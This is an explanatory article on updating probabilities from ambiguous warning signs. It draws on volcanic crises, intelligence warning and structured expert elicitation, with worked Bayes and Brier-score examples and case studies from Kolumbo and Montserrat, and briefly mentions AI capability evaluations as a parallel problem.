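# Updating expert probabilities from warning signs: volcanic crises, intelligence warning and AI capability evaluations

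## Judging a rare event from indirect and changing signs

Volcanic eruptions and surprise military attacks are rare and do great harm. Volcanologists cannot see magma moving kilometres below the ground, and intelligence analysts seldom get to read a foreign government's decision to attack. Both work from *indicators*, which are observable signs, such as earthquakes or troop movements, that give evidence about a *hidden state*, the condition they cannot observe. The signs are ambiguous because they also appear when no eruption or attack follows, and they keep changing. Officials have to decide whether to act before the matter is clear. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and the governments that oversee them now have a similar problem. When a new model does well on a test of dangerous skills, they have to judge how much that changes the chance of real harm.

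### Three settings

*Unrest* is volcanic activity above the normal background that may or may not lead to an eruption. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) reviews reports of unrest at 228 volcanoes from January 2000 to July 2011 and sorts the signs into five kinds: earthquakes, ground deformation, gas, heat, and changes in crater lakes. At large calderas and at stratovolcanoes (the steep, conical kind), about half of the unrest ended in an eruption. The true share may well be lower, because observers report unrest less consistently when it fades. Unrest can be ambiguous even where the instruments are good. On 30 September 2026, instruments at Kīlauea in Hawaii recorded about 40 earthquakes in nine hours and rapid tilting of the ground. The Hawaiian Volcano Observatory wrote in its *USGS Volcano Notice* (2026) that the magma might stop underground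 or might open a fissure in a new place.

Authorities usually have to act before scientists can explain the warning signs. When a swarm of more than 28,000 earthquakes struck around the Greek island of Santorini in early 2025, residents feared an eruption, but the swarm ended after about a month without one, as Andrews (2025) recounted in *National Geographic*. By then the authorities had declared a state of emergency and closed the schools for two weeks, according to the newspaper To Vima. GEOMAR's *Magma Displacement triggered tens of thousands of Earthquakes* (2025) traced the swarm to rising magma, but it was not published until late September. Precautions can also be very costly. On Guadeloupe in 1976, more than 70,000 people left their homes in an evacuation that lasted four months. The volcano produced a series of steam explosions, killed nobody and went quiet. Phillipson and colleagues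 estimated the cost at about $300 million in the money of the time, nine tenths of it for the evacuation and the economic rescue that followed.

In intelligence work, the corresponding task is strategic warning, the search for patterns of activity that point to a major and imminent threat. Warning staffs keep lists of indicators to look for. Zlotnick, an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), used Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the invasion of South Korea in 1950 as his model cases in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. The analyst usually weighs two hypotheses, that things will go on as they are and that they will suddenly change, and the first nearly always turns out to be true. An analyst who predicts "no attack" every week will therefore have an excellent record but miss the attack when it comes. Methods are also hard to test, because years of current reporting may include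 only a handful of real surprises.

For AI, the indicator is typically the result of a *capability evaluation*, a test of what a model can do in, say, computer security or biology. Officials want a *harm probability*, the probability that a defined harm involving AI happens within a stated period. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* that capabilities are "only indicators of risk, not measures of risk". In their pilot exercise, cybersecurity experts who looked at the same test tasks disagreed about what success on them would mean for actual criminals. AI also lacks a record of past cases to count, which volcanology and intelligence warning have at least in part.

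### What a probability needs before any sign arrives

A probability of eruption means little without a *time window*, the period it covers. Rabaul, in Papua New Guinea, had a costly episode of unrest from 1983 to 1985 and erupted about ten years later. Given the same evidence, a forecast of an eruption within fifteen years would have been right, while a forecast of one within a year would have been wrong. Two experts who seem to disagree about a volcano may only be thinking of different time windows.

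Once the window is fixed, the natural starting point is the *base rate*, which is how often the event has happened in comparable past periods or cases. A volcano that has erupted in about one year out of fifty has a base rate of about 2% a year. Analysts have to judge which volcanoes, or which past confrontations between states, are comparable. The *prior probability* is the probability an analyst assigns before considering the new evidence. It often equals the base rate, but the analyst may have other reasons to start higher or lower, and has to rely on judgment where there is no usable record.

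Experts also use judgment when they estimate how strongly a sign bears on the event. *Elicitation* is a formal procedure for obtaining experts' probabilities and their uncertainty about them. The scientific committee that assessed the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat relied on it for years.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule for revising a prior in the light of a sign is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. If an event has probability p, the odds on it are p / (1 − p), so that a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule also needs *conditional probabilities*. P(A | B) is the probability of A given that B is true. With E for "an eruption within the window" and S for the sign, the rule is:

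odds of E after seeing S = odds of E before × P(S | E) / P(S | not E)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the sign is if an eruption is coming than if none is. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(E | S) equals P(S | E) × P(E) / P(S), and the same formula holds with "not E" in place of E, so P(S) cancels when one expression is divided by the other. Zlotnick writes the equation as R = PL, where R is the revised odds, P the prior odds and L the likelihood ratio.

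The volcano with a prior of 2% a year has prior odds of eruption of 0.02 / 0.98, or 1 to 49. A sign ten times as probable before an eruption as otherwise multiplies those odds by ten, giving 10 to 49. The new probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 10 / 59, or about 17%. The sign has raised the probability more than eightfold, but an eruption within the year is still much less likely than not.

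Counting cases makes the result less surprising. Imagine 1,000 years at volcanoes of this kind, 20 with an eruption and 980 without. Suppose the sign appears in 80% of the eruption years and 8% of the others, a likelihood ratio of ten. It then appears in 16 years with an eruption and about 78 without, so only 16 of its 94 appearances come in eruption years. Most come in years without an eruption because there are so many more of those years. If the sign does not appear, the likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.92, and the probability of an eruption that year falls from 2% to about 0.4%.

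The likelihood ratio measures an indicator's *diagnostic value*, which is how strongly it separates the hypotheses. A sign with a ratio of 1 does not change the odds, however alarming it looks. In Zlotnick's simplest example, an analyst judges a deployment of troops to a border twice as likely if war is imminent as if it is not. The ratio is 2, so the odds of war double.

He then shows how that likelihood ratio of 2 can shrink. Suppose a large power has been threatening a small neighbour with grim warnings, shrill propaganda and military alerts, and now moves troops to the frontier. The hypothesis "no invasion" covers two possibilities: the large power intends nothing much, or it intends to apply extreme pressure but stop short of war. The earlier events have almost ruled out the first. A government that wants to frighten its neighbour is about as likely to move troops as one that plans to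 invade, so the likelihood ratio is now close to 1, and the most dramatic sign of the crisis barely changes the odds. If the invasion comes, the troop movement will look like an obvious warning in hindsight. This explains many warning failures better than the usual account, that analysts just overlooked the evidence.

An analyst may multiply the ratios of several signs only if the signs are conditionally independent, meaning that under each hypothesis the chance of seeing one does not depend on having seen the others. Two such signs, each with a ratio of ten, would raise the 2% prior to 67%. But if earthquakes and ground uplift both stem from the same slipping fault, treating them as separate evidence counts one fact twice. Ratios can also change over time. Governments reconsider their decisions, so, as Zlotnick points out, an item that was strong evidence about policy in January may be much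 weaker evidence in February. The analyst therefore has to review old ratios as well as add new ones.

### Reading the evidence backwards

People often infer "this sign means an eruption" from "this sign precedes most eruptions". The second statement is about P(S | E) and the first is about P(E | S). These probabilities can differ widely, and in the worked example P(S | E) is 80% while P(E | S) is 17%.

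Counts from real volcanoes show the same gap. *Global link between deformation and volcanic eruption quantified by satellite imagery* (Biggs, Ebmeier and colleagues, 2014) recorded whether the ground had deformed and whether an eruption had occurred at each of 198 volcanoes that radar satellites had observed systematically for 18 years.

| | Erupted | Did not erupt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground deformed | 25 | 29 | 54 |
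| No deformation seen | 9 | 135 | 144 |
| Total | 34 | 164 | 198 |

Of the 34 volcanoes that erupted, 25 (74%) had deformed, but only 46% of the 54 that deformed erupted. Deformation also occurred at 18% of the volcanoes that did not erupt, so the likelihood ratio is about 4.2. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds of 34 to 164 by 4.2 gives odds of 25 to 29, or the same 46%. Biggs and colleagues class a ratio of 4 as "strong" evidence, yet warn against treating deformation alone as a strong sign of imminent eruption. These positions are consistent because the probability of eruption also depends on the base rate and the time window. A worried official may find it more useful that 94% of the volcanoes without deformation did not erupt.

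These numbers overstate how well deformation warns of eruptions, because they include ground movement during and after eruptions. When Biggs and colleagues excluded this movement, the share of deforming volcanoes that erupted dropped to 31%. The share also varies by type of volcano. In a larger dataset covering three years, it was 33% at hotspot volcanoes, such as those of the Galápagos, and 13% in rift zones, where magma can sit at shallow depth and lift the ground for decades without erupting.

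### Scoring probabilities after the fact

A single outcome cannot prove a forecast of 17% right or wrong, but a long run of forecasts can be checked with a standard tool from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that in its usual form today is the mean of (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event occurs and 0.49 if it does not. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst). (Brier summed the errors for both "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large.) The score also rewards honesty, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 30% gets the best expected score by saying 30%, rather than rounding it down to zero or exaggerating it.

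A raw score is hard to interpret, because some events are easier to forecast than others. The *Brier skill score* therefore compares it with the score of a reference forecast, often the base rate:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one who only matches the reference has a skill of 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. In Brier's illustration, ten rain forecasts score 0.095 in the modern form. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the skill is 1 − 0.095 / 0.21, or 0.55. That reference is a little too hard to beat, since nobody knew beforehand that it would rain three times. Against a climatological guess of 20%, which scores 0.22, the skill is 0.57.

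Rare events are hard to score with this method. Over fifty years with one eruption, a forecaster who says 2% every year gets a Brier score of 0.0196, which looks very good but reflects no skill. One who says 0% every year gets 0.0200. A third, who says 2% in the quiet years and 50% in the year of the eruption, gets a skill score of 0.72, all of it from that one forecast of 50%. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which publishes its guide to such measures through the World Meteorological Organization, cautions that skill scores can be unstable in small samples. Samples of eruptions at one volcano, or of wars, are normally small.

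### State, probability and action

Public warnings often don't separate describing the present state, giving a probability and recommending what to do. New Zealand's volcanic alert levels, which run from 0 to 5, describe the present state. GeoNet, the country's hazard monitoring service, defines them as the current status of each volcano and adds that an eruption may occur at any level. GNS Science (2024), the institute that sets them, says the level "is not a forecast of future activity".

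A volcano's current state and its probability of erupting can even move in opposite directions. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reports that scientists put the chance of another eruption at Whakaari (White Island) within 24 hours at 50–60% on the same day in December 2019 that GeoNet lowered the alert level to 2. The volcano was less active than it had been but still very dangerous. In the reverse case, scientists raised the alert level at Gareloi, a remote Alaskan volcano, after an explosion of less than a minute on 1 October 2026, but the Alaska Volcano Observatory's *USGS Volcano Notice* (2026) called it "not clear" that an eruption had become more likely.

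People outside the observatories sometimes confuse volcanic alert levels with forecasts, which is understandable given how the levels are used. Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) note in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises* that most alert levels do not explicitly forecast activity, but that in many places they help to decide exclusion zones and evacuations. A description of the volcano's present state is thus used as a forecast, although it gives no probability or time window.

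Even with a well-founded probability, the decision to act depends on what the action costs and what it would save. In the simplest case, acting makes sense when the probability exceeds the cost of the action divided by the loss it would avert. A probability of 17% is far more than enough to justify closing a footpath, which might cost a hundredth of the losses it could prevent, but too low to justify emptying a city if that costs three tenths of what it could save. Volcanologists have no special competence in setting those costs. The absence of an eruption does not show that an evacuation was a mistake, because officials who evacuate whenever the probability is 17% will, if the forecasts are well calibrated, see no eruption about five times out of six.

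## How a panel's judgments are tested, weighted and pooled

An official deciding whether to evacuate a town needs a single probability, but a panel of experts usually gives several. On Guadeloupe in 1976, volcanologists argued publicly with one another, journalists and politicians, and their science lost much of its credibility. That experience led Willy Aspinall and Gordon Woo to propose in 1994 that volcanologists use a set procedure to give their opinions during a crisis, as Aspinall (2006) recounts in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*. They had in mind the Classical Model, which Roger Cooke and others at Delft University of Technology had developed for engineering risks. Scientists on Montserrat soon used it during an eruption.

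In the Classical Model, the organisers test the experts before combining their judgments. A *target question* is one the panel was assembled to answer and whose answer is unknown, such as the chance of an eruption within thirty years. A *seed question* is one whose answer the organisers know, or will soon learn, but the experts do not. The experts answer both kinds in the same form. Each expert's results on the seed questions determine how much weight that expert's answers to the target questions receive.

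### Seed questions and the calibration score

A good seed question comes from the experts' own field and calls for judgment more than memory. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study that used the method for foodborne disease, describes the ideal as a quantity that nobody knows when the experts answer but that will become known afterwards. Organisers often have to use obscure facts instead. On Montserrat they asked for the percentage of volcanic deaths worldwide caused by pyroclastic flows (avalanches of hot gas and ash) and for the published cost of a well-known evacuation.

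An expert answers each question with three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the first number (the 5th percentile), a 50% chance of being below the second (the 50th percentile, or median) and a 95% chance of being below the third (the 95th percentile). These numbers divide the possible values into four ranges, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true values over many questions should fall into the four ranges in about those proportions.

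The *calibration score* measures how far they depart from them. Let N be the number of seed questions, p the four probabilities above and s the shares of true answers that actually fell into each range. The relative information of s with respect to p is

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

which is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. (An empty range adds nothing to the sum.) If the expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, 2N × I(s, p) follows approximately a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve for the size of chance discrepancies. The score is

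C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I(s, p))

or, in words, the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly. A high score is therefore good.

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions.

| True answers falling | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2N × I | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
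| Expert B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 21.1 | 0.0001 |

For expert B the sum is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.05) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 1.057, and twenty times that is 21.1. Seven of the ten true answers fell outside B's ranges, which should have contained nine of them. B may know a great deal about volcanoes, but B's uncertainty ranges are too unreliable to use.

Ten questions are enough to tell A from B but not to make fine distinctions. Nobody can score above 0.83 on ten, because a perfect score would require a fractional number of answers in each range. If one true answer had fallen below A's 5th percentile instead of just above A's median, the counts would have been 2, 4, 3, 1 and A's score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes ten as a compromise between statistical power and the experts'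 patience, and defends it by arguing that the differences within real panels are usually large.

They are large mostly because so many experts do badly. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, reviewed 49 Classical Model studies with 530 experts and found that only 27% of the experts scored above 0.05. The rest were usually overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow.

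The calibration score is computed from all of an expert's answers together, rather than by averaging a score such as Brier's over the questions. Cooke objects that a score added up item by item can miss a pattern. For example, an expert who gives heads a probability of one half on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times.

### From scores to weights

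Calibration alone would favour experts who play safe. Someone who gave enormous ranges, with all ten true answers inside them and five on each side of the median, would still score 0.55. The *information score* therefore measures how concentrated an expert's answers are. For each question the analyst takes the span from the lowest to the highest value that anyone on the panel gave (and the true value, if known), adds usually 10% at each end, and spreads the expert's probability evenly within each of the four ranges. With rᵢ for the share of the whole span that range i takes up, the score on that question is

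information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the questions. When the plausible values cover several orders of magnitude, the analyst works with logarithms instead.

Suppose the span runs from 0 to 100. Expert A answers 20, 40 and 60, which gives an information score of 0.56. Expert B answers 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, and scores roughly twice as high, at 1.15. Cooke chose this measure because it responds slowly to changes in width. Within a panel, information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three, while calibration scores can differ by a factor of ten thousand, so experts can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

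An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off α:

w = C × information if C ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

If A and B kept those information scores across all the questions, and there were no cut-off, A would weigh about 4,000 times as much as B. The analyst then averages the experts' probability distributions f, using these weights:

f_DM(x) = Σ wₑ fₑ(x) / Σ wₑ

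The result is called the "decision maker". It is the probability distribution that a single imaginary expert would hold after combining the panel's views in those proportions. The organisers can score it on the seed questions just as they score the real experts.

The theory requires a cut-off so that experts maximize their long-run expected weight by stating what they really believe, but it does not specify the value. Some analysts use 0.05 or 0.01. Others choose the value that gives the decision maker the highest combined score, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Cooke replies that the rest are not rejected, since their reasons stay on record and the weighted experts already capture what the others had to contribute, though sponsors who convened a large panel may find that hard to accept.

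In practice, sponsors negotiate how experts are weighted. Aspinall describes a study of British dams with eleven experts in which the owners first insisted that every expert keep some weight and that the highest weight be at most 100 times the lowest. Further runs required only that at least six experts keep a positive weight. Most results hardly changed, because the experts whose weights fell to zero had carried little weight before.

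### Do the weights beat a plain average?

The alternative is to give each of n experts a weight of 1/n. Equal weighting needs no seed questions and avoids offending experts with low weights. In the 49 studies that Rongen and colleagues examined, the equally weighted decision maker had an average calibration score of 0.32, while nearly three quarters of the individual experts scored below 0.05. Overconfident people tend to be wrong in different directions, so an average of their distributions is wider than any one of them and includes the true value more often. Performance weights raised the average score to 0.40, or to 0.55 with the optimised cut-off. Moving from a typical individual to either kind of pool therefore improves calibration more than moving from equal to performance weights.

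Performance weights also did better than equal weights in most of the 58 studies from 2006 to 2021 in Cooke's own table. They gave better calibration in 45 studies, more information in 56 and a higher product of the two in 53. But in a study of political violence with 16 experts, they lowered the calibration score from 0.44 to 0.13, while in one labelled "GeoPol" they raised it from 0.20 to 0.43. In a Spanish study with five experts, the calibration score was below 0.0001 with either set of weights, because weighting cannot make up for a lack of good experts.

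All these comparisons are in-sample, meaning that they use the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the pool, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage. Cross-validation is fairer because the analyst computes the weights from some of the seed questions and scores the pool on the others. Robert Clemen (2008) did this by leaving out one question at a time and found that performance weights had no reliable advantage over equal weights. His critique appeared with other objections in a journal issue devoted to Cooke's data, and it led to a decade of further testing.

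Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. For example, an expert whose counts on ten questions are 2, 3, 3, 2 has a calibration score of 0.10. Leaving out one of the questions on which the truth fell below the expert's range raises the score on the remaining nine to 0.27. The expert therefore gains influence on the very question they got wrong. The objection is sound, but it shows only that Clemen's test was too harsh, not how a fair test would have come out.

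Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tried to compare performance weights fairly with equal weights. For each of 33 studies, they computed performance weights from every possible selection of 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the remaining 20%. Performance weights scored higher on the product of calibration and information in 26 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001. Cooke reports a later analysis of 49 studies that put the corresponding probability at about two in ten million.

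Performance weights came out ahead in Colson and Cooke's test because the scoring rule multiplies calibration by information. Their calibration was about three quarters that of equal weights, and their information was about double. Rongen and colleagues describe this as more information without a sacrifice of accuracy, which seems generous. A user may also value calibration and information differently than the scoring rule does. An engineer choosing an input for a model may well want the narrower distribution that performance weights give, while an official whose main fear is an eruption that the panel had all but ruled out has some reason to prefer the wider one from equal weights.

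Cooke also describes a test, which involves no pooling, of whether experts on a panel differ only by luck. If they did, randomly shuffling the answers among the panel's members would change nothing important. The test did this 1,000 times for each of the 58 studies and ranked the real panel's average calibration against the shuffled ones on a scale from 0 to 1. By luck alone, the 58 ranks should add up to about 29. They added up to 44, which would happen by chance less than once in a hundred billion trials. He estimates that luck might still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the panels.

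Some experts are better than others at stating their uncertainty, and seed questions can be used to identify them. It is less certain that the same people do better on the target questions. Every test described here scores the pools on seed questions, because the answers to target questions are seldom known in time. Seed questions also ask for quantities, such as a height or a count, whereas many target questions ask for the probability of a single event, and no one can look up that probability later.

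### Discussion between two private estimates

In the Classical Model as Aspinall describes it, experts write down their numbers without influencing one another. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, makes more use of the group. Each expert first studies the question and answers it alone, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. For quantities, the expert also says how likely the range is to contain the true value. A facilitator then shows everyone the answers without names, and the group discusses why they differ. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the facilitator averages these second estimates.

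The experts never have to agree. Discussion brings out evidence that only one person knew and reveals when two people have read a question differently. The second estimate is private so that junior members can disagree with senior ones more freely. Facilitators commonly weight the second estimates equally in the final average, but they can also add seed questions and weight the estimates by performance. IDEA is a way of collecting judgments and the Classical Model is mainly a way of combining them, so a panel can use both. Discussion can lead everyone to rely on the same vivid argument, which brings the estimates closer together and makes the pooled result look more certain than the evidence warrants.

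### The Kolumbo elicitation

Kolumbo is a submarine volcano near Santorini, and gases from its 1650 eruption killed tens of people on the island. *The Kolumbo Volcanic Field, Greece* (Bevilacqua, de' Michieli Vitturi and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 specialists' judgments about the volcano's future. The panel was asked 20 seed questions and 64 target questions, according to *Software-driven structured expert judgment* (Tadini, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2026).

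Good seed questions are hard to find, as *Questionnaires adopted in the Kolumbo elicitation* (2025) shows. Experts were asked how many earthquakes of magnitude 3.5 or more had occurred within 30 km of Kolumbo from 1910 to 2010, how high the tsunami of January 2022 had run up on a particular island in Tonga, and how wide a gas cloud was in a computer model. The organisers excluded as ambiguous a question about the sulphur dioxide from the Tongan eruption that caused the tsunami. The three questions above fairly test whether a volcanologist can put sensible limits on a number, but none resembles the central target question, which was how likely the Kolumbo field was to erupt within 30 years.

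The panel's answer to that question was a median of 0.75%, with a 90% interval from 0.4% to 14% (*Future eruptions of the Kolumbo volcanic field*, Francalanci, Mastroianni and colleagues, 2025). The interval is lopsided, with an upper end nearly nineteen times the median. A weighted average of distributions can easily take this shape because it preserves minority views. A single expert with a tenth of the weight, who put half of their probability above 14%, would be enough to keep the upper end at 14%.

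For a decision about one event, the right single figure for an uncertain probability is its mean. The panel's median of 0.75% is lower than the mean and leaves out much of what the panel was worried about. At least 5% of the distribution lies at 14% or above, another 45% at 0.75% or above, and another 45% at 0.4% or above. These parts alone contribute 0.70, 0.34 and 0.18 percentage points, so the mean is at least 1.2%, and probably a good deal higher.

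The experts gave their answers at workshops on Santorini on 9–12 May 2023 and in Pisa on 18–19 October 2023, more than a year before the earthquake swarm around Santorini in early 2025. The elicitation paper appeared in May 2025, after the swarm had ended, but the 0.75% does not take the swarm into account. It is best treated as a prior probability that has yet to be updated.

The organisers also asked how likely it was that a major unrest crisis at Kolumbo would *not* lead to an eruption within six months. The median answers implied that an eruption was more likely than not. The 2025 swarm ended without one. The questionnaire left the group to define major unrest, but if the swarm counts as major unrest at Kolumbo, it is one case against the panel's judgment. A single case is too little to discredit the panel, but it is a reason to ask the question again.

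The choice of weights made little difference for most of the target questions. The *Extended commentary of the target answers in the Kolumbo elicitation*, by the same team, repeatedly describes the equal-weight and performance-weight results as in broad agreement. Where they differed, performance weights were not obviously better. For a release of carbon dioxide during unrest without an eruption, the panel's median was 6.7% with equal weights and 16.9% with performance weights. Another set of questions was about the composition of the gas in 1650. Apart from water vapour, it should have been nearly all carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide. The equal-weight means for these two gases added up to 96%, but the performance-weight means added up to only about 82%. The commentary suggests that the problem may have been misunderstood, "especially by the more highly-weighted experts", who had done well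 on the seed questions.

Bevilacqua and colleagues also introduce a "Conformity Score", in two versions, which ranks the target questions by how far the experts agree. It helps explain why a pooled distribution is wide. All the experts may be unsure, or each may be fairly sure of something different, in which case new data or more discussion might settle the dispute. On the volume of carbon dioxide that Kolumbo might release, for instance, the ranges of four experts did not overlap at all. High agreement is harder to interpret, because fifteen experts who generalise from the same eruption will agree even if it was not typical. The commentary infers that the 1650 eruption strongly influenced several answers about the next one.

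### How the wording changes the answer

The same panel gave very different answers to two nearly identical questions. The experts' median estimate of the chance that the next eruption would produce a current of volcanic gas was about one in two. When they were asked whether a carbon dioxide release "could occur in association with the next eruption", their median estimate was below one in five, even though any such gas current would consist largely of carbon dioxide. The commentary points to the enormous uncertainty in both answers, which ranged from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

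The wording may have contributed, because both questions mention an eruption "in the next 30 years" and neither says outright that the expert should assume it happens. An expert who assumes the eruption gives the conditional probability of a release, which could reasonably be 50%. An expert who doesn't assume it gives the probability of both an eruption and a release, which cannot exceed the probability of an eruption. If that probability is around 1%, the two answers differ by a factor of at least fifty.

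Discussion revealed at least one such problem. When the organisers showed the first answers on the volume of magma beneath Kolumbo, the experts found that they had understood "eruptible magma" differently and so had not all answered the same question. They revised their answers after talking it over. The organisers also asked the panel several other questions again in Pisa. The chance to correct such misunderstandings is the strongest practical argument for a second round, whatever weights the analyst uses afterwards.

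Experts can contradict themselves even when they understand the technical terms. Donovan, Eiser and Sparks (2017), in *Expert opinion and probabilistic volcanic risk assessment*, surveyed scientists at volcano observatories about the volcanoes they worked on. The survey asked for the chance of a major eruption within 3, 30 and 300 years, in the form "1 chance in N". It also asked within how many years an eruption was certain, and within how many it had at least a 50:50 chance. Of 70 respondents, 50 gave answers that could not all be true.

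Some scientists contradicted themselves within one question format. Ten gave a higher probability for 3 years than for 30, perhaps because they took the longer period to exclude the eruption they expected in the shorter one. Eighteen gave a longer time for an eruption to become 50% likely than for it to become certain. The most common contradiction was between formats. Thirty-two gave probabilities that were too low to fit their own 50:50 dates, as someone would by giving a 10% chance of an eruption within 300 years but a 50% chance within 20. Only five were inconsistent in the opposite direction. Asking for a date thus led scientists to judge eruptions more likely than asking for a probability did, and the survey cannot show which answer was nearer the truth. The scientists' confidence in their answers was almost unrelated to whether the answers were consistent.

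The respondents had no training for the task and their answers had no consequences, so a prepared panel would probably do better. About a fifth of them would not give a "1 in N" chance, some because they thought the uncertainty was too great. A crisis panel that includes only people willing to give numbers may therefore differ from the profession as a whole.

An organiser can guard against much of this with little effort. The question should state the event, the time window and what the expert is to assume. The organiser should ask it in two formats and return any contradictions to the expert before pooling. The Kolumbo team did part of this in Pisa, where it added a question about the time until the next eruption to the earlier one about the chance of an eruption within 30 years. An example can also hint at an answer. The 30-year question came with a note explaining that a chance of 1 in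 5,000 should be written as 0.02%. The note was meant to help with decimals, but it also showed the experts a very small number just before they gave their own.

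## How the Montserrat committee judged and re-judged the hazards

Scientists first used formal elicitation in a volcanic emergency on Montserrat, a Caribbean island for which the UK government is responsible. The Soufrière Hills volcano takes up about a third of the island and began to erupt in July 1995, after some 400 years of quiet. From November lava piled up at the summit in a steep dome, and when a large part of the dome broke off, a pyroclastic flow ran down one of the valleys. About 12,000 people lived on Montserrat, and they could not simply move out of range, because even the northern tip is only about 13 km from the volcano.

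The organisers hurriedly wrote their seed questions in the first weeks, and over the next decade nearly all of the more than seventy scientists and technicians who worked at the observatory answered them. Aspinall sees an advantage in having included local technicians, whom a traditional scientific hierarchy would probably have ignored. He also concedes that calibration scores are harder to justify in volcanology than in a field like meteorology. At full strength, the scoring would have given the highest-weighted person 48,000 times the influence of the lowest. The team usually chose a weaker version of the test to narrow that range (Aspinall 2005, *Performance-based expert judgement*). One such setting cut the ratio to 27 to 1.

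### From experiment to formal assessment

The early forecasts had a mixed record. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (March 1997) called the elicitations "experimental" and reviewed the earlier forecasts. The scientists had rightly expected a long eruption, with most flows running east towards the sea. They had put the chance of a significant explosion at 10%. One occurred on 17 September 1996, and they had not recognised the build-up as it happened.

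The same review shows how hard it can be to score such judgments afterwards. In a new elicitation, fifteen people gave a much lower probability than in November that the Galways Wall, a weakened section of the crater rim, would fail catastrophically, because it had so far only crumbled. The review also warned that flows spilling over the wall were a growing danger to the area around St Patrick's, a village below it. That December a huge avalanche came down that side of the volcano, and the flows that followed buried the village. The review could be counted as a miss for the lowered probability or as a hit for the warning.

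On 25 June 1997 part of the dome collapsed, and pyroclastic flows killed 19 people who had all entered the exclusion zone against official advice. Explosions followed in August, and the authorities moved people out of Salem and the rest of the central area. The scientists then gave officials probabilities for explosions large enough to reach the north of the island. This left officials unsure whether the north was "safe". In November a minister told the British Parliament that the latest advice raised "further concerns about the safety of the north", according to Hansard (1997).

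The scientists met in Antigua from 2 to 5 December to reassess the volcano. Baxter, Woo and Pomonis (1998) used the scientists' judgments in the first full risk assessment, *Preliminary Assessment of Volcanic Risk on Montserrat*, which they prepared with the observatory. They knew of no earlier assessment of this kind for an erupting volcano. A Risk Assessment Panel repeated the exercise in the following years, and the Scientific Advisory Committee on Montserrat Volcanic Activity took over in 2003.

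### One round of assessment

The committee usually met every six months. It began with the observatory's latest measurements and any new research, as Aspinall, Sparks and Wadge (2009) describe in *Risk assessment at the Soufrière Hills volcano, Montserrat*. Members relied on physical models where these were good enough, for instance to predict how far a flow would run, and used elicitation where understanding was weaker. After discussing the evidence and comparable volcanoes, each member privately gave a median and a range for every scenario, and the Classical Model pooled the answers. There were normally 10 to 30 scenarios, because more would have worn the experts out, and most of the probabilities covered the next 12 months.

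Aspinall (2013) gives a typical question put to the committee in *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation*: given current conditions, what is the probability that the first significant development within the next year will be the resumption of lava extrusion? The committee's pooled median was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

The committee then put the probabilities on an *event tree*, a branching diagram of successive events with a conditional probability on each branch. In the 1997 assessment, one path led from a large explosion to heavy ash fall on the inhabited areas. Because high-altitude winds blow towards the north or north-west only about 10% of the time, the scientists put the chance of such a fall at 1 in 1,000 with the usual east–west winds and at 1 in 8,500 with the rarer winds.

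In the last step, the scientists estimated how many people might die. A count in November 1997 had found 4,089 people left on the island, and the scientists divided them among five zones. For each scenario, they estimated what share of each zone it would hit and how far warning or shelter would help. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from the ranges for all these quantities 10,000 times. Baxter and colleagues ran it for four possible distributions of the population.

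| Where people live | One or more deaths in six months | Ten or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| As in November 1997 | 9–13% | 1.0–1.5% |
| Exclusion zone strictly enforced | 0.35–0.5% | 0.26–0.35% |
| Everyone north of Lawyer's Mountain | 0.18–0.22% | 0.10% |
| Everyone in the northernmost zone | 0.12–0.15% | 0.04% |

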